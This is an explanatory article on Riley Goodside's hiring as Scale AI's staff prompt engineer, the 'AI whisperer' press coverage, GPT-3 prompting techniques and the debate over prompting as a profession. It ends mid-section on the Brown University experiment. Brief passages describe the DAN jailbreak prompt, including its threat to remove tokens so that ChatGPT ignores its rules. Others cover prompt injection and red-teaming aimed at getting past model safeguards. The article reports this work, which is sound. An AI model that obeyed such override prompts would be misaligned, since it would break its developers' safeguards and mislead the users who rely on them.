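# Riley Goodside's hiring as Scale AI's staff prompt engineer and the "AI whisperer" coverage

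## How Riley Goodside came to be hired by Scale AI

Riley Goodside is a data scientist who became known in 2022 for posting his experiments with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. That December, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies data to AI developers, hired him as its staff prompt engineer. Two months later, The Washington Post's *Have you heard of an AI whisperer*, by Drew Harwell, opened with him at his keyboard. Its original headline was "Tech's hottest new job: AI whisperer. No coding required." Since then, people on both sides of the debate over whether prompt engineering is a real job have used Goodside as the standard example of a prompt engineer.

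A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Prompt engineering means writing, testing and revising prompts until a model reliably gives the wanted result, and a prompt engineer is someone employed to do this. The press called such a person an "AI whisperer".

### What GPT-3 demanded of its users

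GPT-3 came out in 2020. The essayist Gwern explained in *GPT-3* that the model picks up a task from a description or a few examples in the user's prompt, without anyone training or programming it in the normal way.

Continuing a text is different from answering a question. If a prompt reads like the start of an exam paper, a good continuation is more exam questions. The user therefore had to write a text whose most likely continuation was what they wanted, and in 2022 small details could ruin the result. Goodside described several such details in Interconnects' 2024 podcast *Interviewing Riley Goodside on the science of prompting*, where he remarked that people forget "how fiddly prompt engineering used to be".

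One rule was never to end a prompt with a space. GPT-3 processes text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are chunks of text about four characters long on average, and a word's token usually includes the space before it. After "The capital of France is", the natural next token is "Paris" with a space already attached. If the user typed that space, it became a separate token, and the model had to continue from a sequence that seldom appeared in its training text. This made the output worse, with no on-screen explanation.

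GPT-3 also repeated itself by default. Users countered this with two settings, the frequency penalty and the presence penalty, which lower the score of tokens that have already appeared. The frequency penalty grows with every repetition, while the presence penalty is a flat deduction. Choosing the values took some trial and error, because a high penalty also discourages words that a text needs to repeat.

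GPT-3 also made up answers to questions that had none, unless the prompt mentioned that declining was allowed. Goodside said in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, another podcast from 2024, that the model "would very reliably never say I don't know".

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

The best-known dispute over this last habit began in June 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* in The Economist. The article included absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that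 it had no idea. He concluded that there were no concepts behind the fluent prose, only a huge store of absorbed text.

Goodside retold this episode on Interconnects as a lesson in prompting. He recalled that someone, he believed OpenAI researcher Nick Cammarata, had shown that almost all the failures went away once the prompt told GPT-3 to answer silly questions with "yo be real".

He described the trick correctly and credited the right inventor, but he got the occasion wrong. Cammarata wrote his prompt in 2020 in reply to Kevin Lacker, who had tested GPT-3 and found that it said a blade of grass has one eye. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* recounts that Cammarata put a short introduction before Lacker's questions. It described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two nonsense questions as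 examples. In June 2022, a user called "rictic" on the discussion forum LessWrong used the idea to respond to Hofstadter in a post titled *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Rictic's prompt simply told GPT-3 to say "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that actually happened. The British programmer Simon Willison shared the wording with his readers under the title *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*.

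Cammarata admitted that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of his prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 caught 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven questions it wrongly rejected were unanswerable, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

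The individual mistakes are more instructive than the score. At first GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the examples fixed this. But one of the nonsense examples was about rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 went on to reject a reasonable question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. People writing prompts in 2022 faced this problem daily. Each fix could introduce a new fault, which they could find only by testing more questions.

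Hofstadter's side had a decent reply to all this. Davis (2022), a note that the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis posted that same June, raised the suspicion that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and not sense from nonsense. Davis ran an experiment to check. A commenter under rictic's post found a case that fits the suspicion: GPT-3 said "yo be real" to a question about the great-grandparents of President Warren Harding, who certainly existed. (A second commenter reran the question and got names, though probably not the right ones.)

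Another commenter objected that the prompt gives away half the answer. If only one question in ten thousand is nonsense, a model needs strong evidence, and probably some real understanding of bridges and countries, to decide that a particular question is nonsense. A prompt that tells the model to expect nonsense makes the odds more like one in three, so weaker clues are enough, such as how rarely the words "transport" and "Egypt" appear side by side.

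That objection seems right to me as far as understanding goes, one might say, but it leaves the practical point standing.

One added instruction made the same model refuse the same questions it had answered with confident rubbish. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski shows the same effect with different wording in slides hosted by the National Academies. His prompt told GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense", and it did so when asked about the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who could find such instructions quickly was useful to have on staff.

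The trick didn't stay useful for long. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a commenter on rictic's post reported that it handled the questions without a special prompt, and linked to a tweet by Goodside. Scale hired Goodside the next month.

### From dating apps to GPT-3

Goodside finished a computer science degree in 2009 with little interest in language processing, which at the time dealt with problems like working out which name a pronoun refers to. Harwell reported that his first real machine-learning job came in 2011 at the dating app OkCupid, where he worked on the algorithms that recommend matches. By the end of 2021 he was at Grindr, another dating app, working on recommendation systems and data modelling. He left and took what he later called "sort of a sabbatical" to catch up on language models.

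Goodside told the news site Semafor in July 2023 that he first used a language model in 2021, when he played AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which GPT-3 wrote the story as the player typed. Players soon noticed that they could raise their score by asking the game to reward them with 20,000 points. "They hadn't considered the case that somebody might just ask," Goodside said of the game's developers.

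After AI Dungeon, he still thought language models were mainly good for mimicry and creative writing. Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for computer code, changed his mind. Much of the Python, R and Julia he had written over the years was boilerplate that Codex could probably write. He started on an extension to connect Codex to a code editor but never released it. Instead, he looked for advice on how to prompt these models. He found little beyond screenshots of funny completions, so he began posting his own examples on Twitter.

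In 2022, Goodside found that GPT-3 could follow a full page of instructions, and this finding seems to have mattered most to him. OpenAI had trained the model to follow short instructions, such as a request for ten ideas for an ice cream shop. Goodside gave it a page of steps to carry out in order. It made some mistakes, but the approach worked with some feel for what the model could and couldn't do. He asked a member of OpenAI's technical staff whether they had expected this. They hadn't, because they had trained the model on shorter examples and it had generalized. "That was my first clue that maybe I'm onto something here," he told Semafor.

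The people who built GPT-3 did not know everything it could do, and an outsider with ordinary access and a lot of free time could find out. This is a better argument for hiring Goodside than any of the viral screenshots.

Goodside spent most of 2022 posting about text-davinci-002, then the current version of GPT-3, and The Cognitive Revolution counted his account among the must-follows in AI. Its host, Nathan Labenz, credits him as one of the first people to connect a language model to a program that runs code and returns the result, a precursor to today's AI agents. Goodside also followed academics and engineers at the research labs and, in his words, "elbowed my way in". He told Labenz in 2024 that the posting had been, to some extent, "a campaign to break into the AI industry"; he had less reason to continue once it had worked.

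Harwell left out Goodside's job at CopyAI, which sells software that writes marketing text with language models, and Goodside skipped it when he described his path on Interconnects. The biography that Scale published in August 2023 for a talk, Scale Events' *The Past and Future of Prompt Engineering*, lists him as a data scientist at "OkCupid, Grindr, and CopyAI", as do the notes to The Gradient's podcast *The Art and Craft of Prompt Engineering*. Neither biography gives dates. If the order is chronological, which is the natural reading, he worked at CopyAI between Grindr and Scale, most likely in 2022. He would then have had an employer in the language-model business before Scale noticed him, and his move from sabbatical to job offer would have been somewhat less abrupt than it is usually described.

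### Why Scale AI wanted a prompt engineer

Alexandr Wang founded Scale in 2016. He was 19 and a student at MIT, according to Stanford eCorner's *Better AI Through Better Data [Entire Talk]* (2022). The company supplied labelled data, which it produced using human workers and software. An AI system that has to recognize pedestrians, for instance, needs many pictures in which somebody has marked the pedestrians. *Scale AI*, a profile by Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed the company, lists customers including General Motors, Instacart, the US Army, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

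Several of those customers were building language models. Semafor reported that by mid-2023 they could also pay Scale to test a model with many intricate prompts to find its weaknesses. In this practice, called red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults.

Harwell writes, in a single sentence about the hire, that some of Goodside's prompts had attracted attention online and that Scale took him on to help communicate with AI models, which Wang described as "a new kind of computer". On that view, the models needed operators, no university was training them in 2022, and a year of public screenshots was about as good a credential as anyone had. Scale probably had an equally strong commercial reason, since it sold services to companies that make language models and Goodside had spent a year cataloguing how one of those models failed. Goodside told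 Semafor he took the job because he wanted to make the models safer and more reliable, and few jobs let a person work on that directly.

The timing of the hire is a little surprising, because weeks later, on January 10, 2023, Wang announced that Scale was laying off 20% of its staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI unicorn ScaleAI, valued at $7.3 billion, lays off 20% of its* (2023) put the workforce at about 450 in February 2022, and Wang blamed the economy after a period of rapid hiring. Creating a new senior post so close to layoffs suggests that Wang took the idea seriously, though one salary is also an inexpensive way to get press coverage.

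The month of the hire and Wang's phrase come from Harwell's reporting. The host of the Interconnects interview placed the move around the release of ChatGPT, which is consistent with the month Harwell gave.

### Whether Goodside was the first

"Staff" in Goodside's title is a rank. At US technology companies, a staff engineer ranks above a senior engineer and usually leads technical work across several teams. A later Scale advertisement, *Staff Software Engineer, Full Stack*, listed the grade as "L6", with at least seven years of experience and a salary between $252,000 and $315,000. Scale later recruited entry-level prompt engineers too. Accel's *Prompt Engineer*, a listing for new graduates, listed a bachelor's degree and the ability to write scripts in Python or TypeScript as qualifications.

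"The first staff prompt engineer" means the first prompt engineer of that rank, which is a much smaller claim than "the first prompt engineer". Podcast hosts made the smaller claim. The notes to *The Prompt Engineering Revolution with Riley Goodside* (2023), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution from April 18, called him "the world's first Staff Prompt Engineer", and Labenz used the phrase again in 2024. The Gradient also called him "the first" but left out "the world's". Scale's own biography of him, from August 2023, gave the title without saying he was the first to hold it. The press was vaguer. SiliconANGLE's *It won't be long before we are all chatbot prompt engineers* (2023) called him "one of the first, albeit self-proclaimed, prompt engineers". "Self-proclaimed" is unfair, since Scale had by then been paying him under that title for more than half a year.

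None of the hosts gave evidence for their claim, but they may well be right. A new job title at a high grade was unusual enough in 2022 that an earlier holder would probably have spoken up.

The larger claim is false, because Andrew Mayne, a novelist, was doing the work at OpenAI well before Goodside posted his first screenshot. In *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*, Mayne writes that he responded to the announcement of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019 by joking that he would soon be an out-of-work novelist. He then received early access to GPT-3 and tested it constantly, measuring, among other things, how long a prompt could get before the model lost track of it. He showed his findings to the team that sold access to the model, and the team began to bring him its clients' questions and eventually offered him a job. He was working for OpenAI a year after the GPT-2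 announcement. His official title was "Member of Technical Staff", where "staff" means only that he worked there.

Mayne's claim to have been first also rests on his own word, and it covers only OpenAI. Still, it is enough to show that at least one company was paying someone to engineer prompts more than two years before Scale did. Scale added the job title in December 2022. Goodside told Semafor that he didn't know who had coined "prompt engineer", and that the "engineer" had started out as something of a joke, like calling a Subway worker a "sandwich artist".

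## How the Washington Post described the job, and what the work was

Harwell's article came out on February 25, 2023. Willison (2023), in *Tech's hottest new job*, linked to it the same day under its original headline, which ended with "No coding required." Two days later, a South African newspaper ran the article under a different headline that didn't include the phrase. The phrase doesn't appear in the article's text either.

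In The Washington Post, Harwell defined the job as creating and refining the prompts that people type into an AI system, in the hope of getting the best result. He wrote that prompt engineers "program in prose" and quoted a tweet by Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI: "The hottest new programming language is English." These descriptions are right about prompting itself, since someone who wants an essay from ChatGPT doesn't need Python, but two of the three employers whose vacancies Harwell cited still asked for programming skills.

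### The prompt about arithmetic

The article opens with Goodside typing "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". Harwell presented this as Goodside asserting dominance over the machine. A copy of the prompt on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has fuller wording and reads more like a user manual. Goodside granted that GPT-3 could do basic sums and had an impressive memory. He said it couldn't do any calculation that a person couldn't do in their head, and complained that it tended to make up "highly specific, but wrong, answers". Then he told GPT-3 that it now had access to Python and gave it a form to fill in, with places for the question, code to compute the result, the code's output and the answer.

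The form worked around a gap in GPT-3's training data. As Goodside explained on The Cognitive Revolution, a writer who mentions in passing what 57 times 125 is has usually used a calculator, so the steps don't appear in the text. A model trained on such text learns to jump straight to a number, with no method for reaching the right one (7,125). Writing a line of Python to do the multiplication is much easier, and the form made such a line the natural continuation of a hard question. Python then calculated the answer, and GPT-3 only had to copy it into the last field.

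Goodside's prompt told GPT-3 that "we hooked you up" to Python, but at first Goodside pasted GPT-3's code into Python by hand and pasted the results back. He explained this to a reader who asked what was doing the calculating, in the Twitter thread where Goodside (2022) posted the prompt on September 10. He agreed with another reader that the idea wasn't new, and thought the only part that might be new was that plain instructions were enough, without extra training. He warned people to try it only in a security sandbox, because the prompt would "gladly delete your hard drive if asked". He also showed that the method worked with Google results, by telling GPT-3 that it was the future and that it had to find out whether Harry Styles was single.

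LangChain, a software library for building on language models, later reused the arithmetic prompt, so it had a practical use. But Goodside wrote it three months before Scale hired him, which means Harwell's opening scene shows the hobby that led to the job.

### Premises, personas and steps

Goodside told Harwell that the trick was to construct for the model "a story that can only be completed in one way". He cited a 2021 research paper for the idea that prompting is mostly a matter of "constraining behavior", or closing off options until only the operator's "desired continuation" remains. Harwell didn't name the paper, but it is almost certainly Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which has a section titled "Prompt programming as constraining behavior" that also contains the phrase "desired continuation". The paper also gives a reason for each of the remaining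 techniques in the article.

Reynolds and McDonell's example of a bad premise is the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 often continued with another French sentence, which was reasonable because the prompt doesn't rule out a longer French passage. It helps to start a new line after the sentence, to write "this French sentence" in the instruction, or to put the sentence in quotation marks, though a longer French passage may also contain quotation marks. Reynolds and McDonell got the most reliable results by putting "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, because text that follows "English:" is unlikely to be in French.

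A persona is another way to narrow the model's options. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warned that spelling this out could produce a comic dialogue in which the model always says the user is wrong and sounds more and more exasperated. They recommended setting the scene as a conversation between a teacher and a student, because existing scenes of that kind already show the right behaviour. Goodside made much the same case to Harwell, describing a persona as a character that helps the model pick the right response from a vast number of possibilities.

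The paper reports results from a single translation task, measured in BLEU, which scores a translation by how much of its wording matches a human translation. On a mid-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's standard prompt without examples scored 18.7, a prompt in which a "masterful French translator" translates the phrase "flawlessly" scored 32.9, and the bare layout with the two colons scored 33.3. On a smaller model, the translator prompt scored higher than the bare layout, 26.5 to 23.5. Most of the gain seems to have come from leaving GPT-3 nothing sensible to write except English, and the translator character seems to have been one of several ways to do that.

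Harwell also reported that Goodside told GPT-3 to "think step by step". If GPT-3 has to answer immediately, it has a single pass of computation to find the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps, each step becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it can build on that step. Goodside refined this by planting the phrase "as a false memory of the last thing the model has said". This was possible because GPT-3 received one running text, with no separate record of who had written which part. If its own answer seemed to have begun with a promise to go step by step, the most likely continuation was the steps.

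The false memory in this technique is meant to make the model give its reasoning before its answer. *Algorithm Whisperers*, a summary of Harwell's article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, omits this point and instead describes Goodside as asking the model to explain itself over several turns of conversation after it makes a mistake.

Even then it can fail, as an example from Reynolds and McDonell shows. They gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x*x, asked for f(f(3)) and added "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 gave 27 in its first line, correctly calculated that f(3) is 9, and then repeated 27 instead of the correct answer, 81. Elsewhere in the paper they warn that once a model has stated a verdict, further reasoning only rationalizes it, which fits what happened here.

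Harwell's article also covers prompt injection, in which text from a user overrides the instructions that a product's developer gave the model.

### Several kinds of work under one name

Harwell wrote that the work was "becoming increasingly professionalized", and backed this with three vacancies. He also gave figures from two online marketplaces.

The best-remembered vacancy was at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the language model Claude. It advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at a salary of $175,000 to $335,000. Less than two weeks later, Fortune gave the job its own article, *Someone with a ‘hacker spirit’ can earn over $300,000* (Thier, 2023). The word "librarian" was meant seriously. Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer and Librarian* lists the duties as finding the best prompts for customers' tasks, storing them in a library that others can search, and writing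 tutorials, so much of the work was teaching and documentation. Anthropic admitted that the position was "a bit hard to hire for", since the field was arguably less than two years old, and invited people without a track record to experiment with Claude or GPT-3 and show what they had managed. The copy of the listing on the prompt-sharing site PromptHero shows 466 applicants.

Boston Children's Hospital wanted someone quite different. Harwell described its "AI prompt engineer" as someone who would help write scripts for analysing health-care data. The full listing, which PromptHero also kept, adds building machine-learning models and adapting general language models to medicine, so the job was machine-learning engineering with prompt writing added. The hospital hired Dinesh Rai, an emergency physician who had also developed AI applications.

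Children's Hospital Association's *The Newest Role in Children's Hospitals* (2024) illustrates Rai's sort of work with an office mailbox. Software has a language model classify each incoming email as finance, legal, HR or IT, then forwards it to that department. Nobody chats with the model, and a program can easily catch any answer outside those four. Here too the designer makes the system reliable by restricting the model to a few usable answers, but most of the effort goes into the software around the prompt. Rai said that by then his job was "less about actual prompt engineering" and more about fitting models into such pipelines.

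The London law firm Mishcon de Reya mainly wanted someone who knew the law. Mishcon de Reya's *GPT Legal Prompt Engineer* calls for a deep understanding of legal practice and of how law firms run, along with experience of GPT-3 and similar models. Applicants had to propose a legal task for ChatGPT and send screenshots of their prompts and its output. The firm's chief strategy officer, Nick West, spoke of finding a person who could "twin knowledge of the law" with expertise in the models. (The announcement in which Mishcon de Reya quoted West also expanded NLP, the usual abbreviation for natural language processing, as "neurolinguistic programming", which is a self-help technique. The firm did need the help.)

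Other prompt engineers sold their work on PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts. About 700 wrote prompts there on commission, for instance for an e-book script or a "motivational life coach", and 25,000 accounts had bought or sold prompts since 2021. Many of the prompts were for image generators, where the usual method is to combine many artistic terms, such as "golden hour" and "cinematic". The Washington Post gave the price of one 50-word image prompt as $1.99. A seller would need about 168,000 sales at that price to gross the top salary Anthropic was offering. On Fiverr, a freelance site, Harwell counted more than 9,000 listings for AI artists, including one who would draw a customer's dreams for $5.

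Prompt sellers depended on keeping their prompts secret, and the artist who won a Colorado State Fair competition with an AI image refused to reveal a prompt that he said had taken him 80 hours. Anthropic, by contrast, was going to pay its librarian to give good prompts away. So the three vacancies are decent evidence that some employers would pay for skill with language models in early 2023, but weak evidence that a single profession was forming. A person who could do the law firm's job would probably not have met the hospital's requirements, and the marketplace figures measure a trade in which nobody needed an employer.

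### What Goodside did at Scale

Harwell wrote little about Goodside's daily work at Scale AI. Some of that work was public writing, including a comparison of Claude with ChatGPT that the company published on its blog on January 17, 2023. *Riley Goodside*, a short profile on the site of the machine-learning podcast TWIML, names him as a co-author and adds that he had since moved his focus to red teaming.

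Goodside confirmed this in his interview with Semafor in July 2023. He said a big part of his recent work was on Scale's red-teaming products. The aim was to understand "the shape of misbehavior", by which he meant all the ways somebody might get a model to do something its developer didn't want, such as writing spam or erotica. He was also thinking about innocent users who misunderstand how a model works and let bad results slip into important work. Harwell had written that when people get ChatGPT to say embarrassing things, its developers can use the failures to fix the weakness, and he quoted the remark "This mischief is part of the plan." He didn't mention that Scale sold this kind of testing as a service.

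Scale also sold ordinary prompting. Anthropic's *Partnering with Scale* lists "expert prompt engineering and model validation" among the services Scale offered to businesses building on Claude.

Goodside also told Semafor that Scale was exploring synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. A year later, on The Cognitive Revolution, he explained one way to make it. An engineer prompts a model to answer a set of questions step by step, keeps only the chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and trains the model on those. The model learns the habits of reasoning that tend to work for it in particular. Skill with prompts matters here because better prompts produce better material, but the customer gets an improved model and never sees the prompts.

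This work is very different from coaxing clever answers out of a chatbot. Goodside had cited safety and reliability as his reasons for joining Scale. He said that making models safer had a reputation for needing a genius to find a permanent mathematical solution, but that there was plenty to do along the way.

Goodside was frank about the drawbacks of safety training. When Semafor asked whether people like him would rather have the raw models, he answered "Absolutely." He mentioned the "alignment tax", a drop in scores on many standard tests after safety training, and said people were right to be annoyed by needless refusals. He also missed the fun of older models. If a user claimed that the invented word "fluxeluvevologist" was in the Oxford English Dictionary, an older model would give a ridiculous etymology for it. If a user asked who it was, the model might reply that it was a student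 in Ohio, which is a plausible continuation of a text in which someone asks a stranger that question. ChatGPT replies that it is ChatGPT, which Goodside thought was useful but lost some of the magic. He was a little sad about this change, though his own red-teaming work helped developers build such models.

### "No coding required"

In its advertisements, Scale AI asked its prompt engineers to find ways past the safeguards of language models, train other staff in red teaming, and write scripts that create data and test for vulnerabilities. It also wanted knowledge of statistics and familiarity with measures such as BLEU (misspelled "BLUE" in the advertisement). It accepted a degree in linguistics or philosophy in place of a quantitative one, provided the applicant could write code. Scale also advertised for a manager to lead a team of what it called "experimental engineers". Anthropic's *Prompt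 Engineer & Librarian* shows that by April 2024 the company had raised both the pay and the technical requirements for its librarian.

| Job | Programming the employer asked for | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer and librarian, Anthropic, early 2023 | At least basic skills; small Python programs | $175,000 to $335,000 |
| The same job, Anthropic, by April 2024 | A firm grasp of Python; data structures and algorithms | $250,000 to $375,000 |
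| AI prompt engineer, Boston Children's Hospital (PromptHero) | Five years of coding in Python or a similar language | None listed |
| GPT legal prompt engineer, Mishcon de Reya | No programming language named | None listed |
| Prompt engineer for new graduates, Scale (Accel) | Scripts in Python or TypeScript | $120,000 to $145,000 |
| Prompt engineering manager, Scale AI | Python, TypeScript or JavaScript; five years of engineering | None listed |

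The headline is accurate for the law firm and PromptBase, but wrong for the other jobs in the article, including the best-paid one. It is also wrong about Goodside. He was a data scientist by trade, and the prompt in the article's first paragraphs works only if someone runs the Python that GPT-3 writes. *Algorithm Whisperers* began by telling job seekers to improve their language skills, but ended by advising anyone counting on the job title to learn to code.

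The headline still has some merit. A determined beginner could learn to write "small Python programs" in a few months, and Goodside's most important discovery, that GPT-3 could follow a page of instructions, required no code. Employers also often settle for less than they advertise. "Only a little coding required" would have been about right for Anthropic's first listing, but not for the hospital's.

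Goodside didn't make grand claims for the title. Besides the joke about the "sandwich artist", he gave Semafor the example of "social engineering", which means getting what you want from people on the phone by smooth talking. He explained that people in tech use "engineer" this way for anything they game and fiddle with. A prompt engineer tries many prompts and keeps whichever works best. He added that choosing between them could involve "a lot of empirical rigor". This part of the job calls for code, because comparing twenty prompts on a thousand questions by hand would take weeks.

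The idea that the job needed no technical knowledge persisted after the headline. Albergotti (2023) introduced the interview in *What does an AI prompt engineer actually do* by writing that prompt engineering "doesn't require any understanding of what's under the hood". Later in the same newsletter, Goodside explained that language models are bad at writing text backwards because they process tokens, not letters.

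## The argument over whether prompt engineering could be a profession

People had been arguing about the future of prompt engineering since at least 2022, well before Harwell's article appeared. Shackell (2023), in *Prompt engineering*, wrote that the article "did a lot to seed the notion" that prompt engineers are AI whisperers. He was probably right about the name, which later stories repeated.

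That year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "I don't think we'll be doing prompt engineering in five years" (Fore, 2025, *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*). On January 23, 2023, *Prompt Engineering Shouldn't Exist* (Rickard, 2023) mentioned Scale's new hire and Anthropic's vacancy and predicted that prompt engineering wouldn't last. About two weeks later The Atlantic published Charlie Warzel's *The Most Important Job Skill of This Century*. In it Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, suggested that prompting might be a placeholder until AI systems could work out what people want from a bare request. He also called prompting "programming in prose", very close to how Harwell described the job later that month.

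Axios published *AI's rise generates new job title* on February 22, three days before Harwell's article, and it already covered most of the debate. It mentioned the vacancies at the Boston hospital and the London law firm, and quoted a tweet in which Altman called writing a great prompt for a chatbot persona "an amazingly high-leverage skill". It also quoted Mollick's view that prompt engineer "is not the job of the future".

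After The Washington Post featured Goodside and called the job "AI whisperer", other outlets concentrated on pay. The Los Angeles Times published *$335,000 pay offered for ‘AI whisperer’ jobs in red-hot market* in late March. The figure was the top of the range for one vacancy, the librarian job at Anthropic. The prompt engineer in the story was Albert Phelps, a 29-year-old history graduate who worked for part of the consultancy Accenture. He said a typical day meant writing five prompts and having about 50 interactions with ChatGPT. A recruiter said that British salaries started at £40,000 and that some candidates were looking for £200,000 to £300,000, though the higher figures are not evidence of what employers paid. Later in the article, the founder of a design studio warned that the hiring boom "might be a sign of froth".

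The economist Anton Korinek was more sober in an April 2023 Marketplace interview, *As chatbots are deployed, AI whisperers will be employed*. He expected a few hundred prompt engineers within a year, maybe a few thousand, and told listeners not to count on finding a job with that title. The salaries surprised him a little, since people should be able to learn the skill fairly quickly. He thought they were high because employers needed somebody immediately and very few people had the experience. If so, the pay reflected a temporary shortage. Even so, The Spokesman-Review was still covering the rise of prompt engineering positions at the end of November.

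### A skill, a job and a profession

Altman's statements about prompt engineering differ but are compatible, because they answer different questions. In 2022 he predicted that it would not last beyond five years. In 2023 he called prompt writing a high-leverage skill, and in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Explained*, he named prompt engineer as the first entirely new job that AI had created.

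Prompting is a skill if people can learn to get better results than a beginner gets. It is a job if an employer pays someone mainly to do it, and a profession if there are enough such jobs, over enough years, for people to train for the work and make a career of it. Scale showed that the job existed when it hired Goodside, and after that only the number of jobs was in doubt. In much of the 2023 argument, one side disputed that prompting could be a profession while the other defended it as a skill.

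### Better models and harder requests

Altman expected people to tell computers what they wanted in ordinary language. In *AI for the Next Era*, a 2022 conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, he described a user refining a request in dialogue until "the computer just does it for you". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called prompt engineering a "transitory term that's relevant only thanks to flaws in our models". In The Decoder's *Prompt engineering is "a bug, not a feature"*, his colleague Logan Kilpatrick said that a special prompt could sometimes improve performance by five percent, but that good results would soon take a tenth of the effort and such prompts would no longer be worth writing.

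People who doubted that prompt engineering could be a profession had good evidence. Less than six months after people used the "yo be real" instruction to answer Hofstadter, ChatGPT had already made it unnecessary.

Goodside quoted Sutskever's tweet to Semafor and said it was probably true in the long run. But he thought people would respond to better models by asking for harder things. Once they could get an essay with a plain request, they would want a whole novel with no plot holes, and prompt engineering would move on to that.

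In 2024 Goodside told The Cognitive Revolution that prompt engineering moves like a forest fire, which keeps burning along its perimeter while no single tree burns for long. The trees are individual tricks. Once prompt engineers have used a trick to make better training data, the next model does well without it. Goodside thought this was a good thing, though it meant that prompt engineers were making their own knowledge obsolete.

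Goodside's forest fire comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks there will soon be nothing left to learn about prompting, but it is a much weaker argument that prompt engineering can be a profession. People who train for a career expect most of what they learn to stay useful for years, and in his comparison each new generation of models makes that knowledge obsolete. The comparison also leaves open how many people will be needed at the frontier and whether they will call themselves prompt engineers.

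Rickard thought that software engineers would take over the work. A developer starts with one prompt with a gap for the user's request, then adds conditions, and then needs several prompts that pass results to one another. In his example, someone asks GPT to find a customer's file and calculate its checksum, a short code for verifying the file's contents. The model refuses or gives a plausible but wrong answer. If the developer instead asks for a list of steps in a fixed format, ordinary programs can carry them out. Rickard considered this systems engineering, with clever wording only a small part of it. Goodside came to a similar view. He said in 2024 that prompt engineering was becoming "more programming than poetry", a change he had expected sooner.

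Latent Space's *Why "Prompt Engineering" and "Generative AI" are overhyped* suggested making prompts "invisible" by building them into products. Users could then stop writing careful prompts, but someone at the company would still have to write them. *In defense of prompt engineering* (Willison, 2023), published four days before Harwell's article, included this kind of work in its definition, using the term for both expert knowledge of how to write prompts and building software around them. Better models could make that knowledge much less valuable to an office worker even as a growing number of developers built such software.

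### Whether prompting is only guesswork

Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a linguist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that prompting wasn't a science: "let's poke the bear in different ways and see how it roars back". He didn't think the models had any deep understanding of language, and he worried that prompt engineering would lead people to overestimate both its rigour and the reliability of the answers. Harwell summed up such criticism by writing that prompt engineers might have only "the illusion of control", since one prompt can produce dozens of conflicting answers. Goodside acknowledged that in some AI circles "prompt engineer" had already become an insult for people who tinkered with a bag of tricks.

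Willison agreed about the unpredictability but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a programmer can learn Python well enough to know what a piece of code will do, but even the people who trained a language model have to try a prompt to find out what it does. A good prompt engineer therefore has to run experiments constantly, keep detailed notes, and work out which parts of a prompt affect the output.

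His own best example shows how often people skip that last step. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a prompt for getting ChatGPT to ignore its rules. One early version gave the chatbot 35 tokens and threatened to take some away whenever it refused a request. Language models were bad at counting, so the threat was very likely useless, and later versions dropped it. The people who copied it had seen the prompt work and assumed, probably wrongly, that the threat helped. Their mistake strongly supports Steinert-Threlkeld's argument.

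Still, we can check whether a prompt gives its author any control by counting how often it works. With the longer version of Cammarata's prompt, the model answered most of the test questions correctly. That is real control, though nobody should rely on a single answer for anything important. Steinert-Threlkeld was right to worry about reliability, but calling the control an illusion goes too far.

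Willison added to his defence in March 2024, when researchers were building tools that let a language model improve its own prompts. One article about this research advised people to "just develop a scoring metric" and leave the rest to the machine. Willison objected to "just", because working out which of two prompts is better was still among the hardest problems in the field. Someone has to decide what a good legal summary looks like before a machine can search for the prompt that produces it. This work needs skilled people, but they could as easily be lawyers or software testers as prompt engineers.

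### The Brown University experiment

Harwell also cited a 2021 experiment at Brown University as evidence that researchers disagreed about whether prompts had any value. His two-sentence description is too short to show what the experiment found.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave language models pairs of statements and had them decide whether the second followed from the first. For example, "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" does not imply that someone found them. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates to put around these pairs. Some contained a sensible question, such as whether we are justified in saying the second statement. Others contained a misleading one, such as whether the text was grammatical or was sports news. A third group contained an irrelevant remark, for instance about making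 soup stock with bonito flakes, and a fourth added no words. With every template, a "yes" counted as correct only if the second statement followed from the first.

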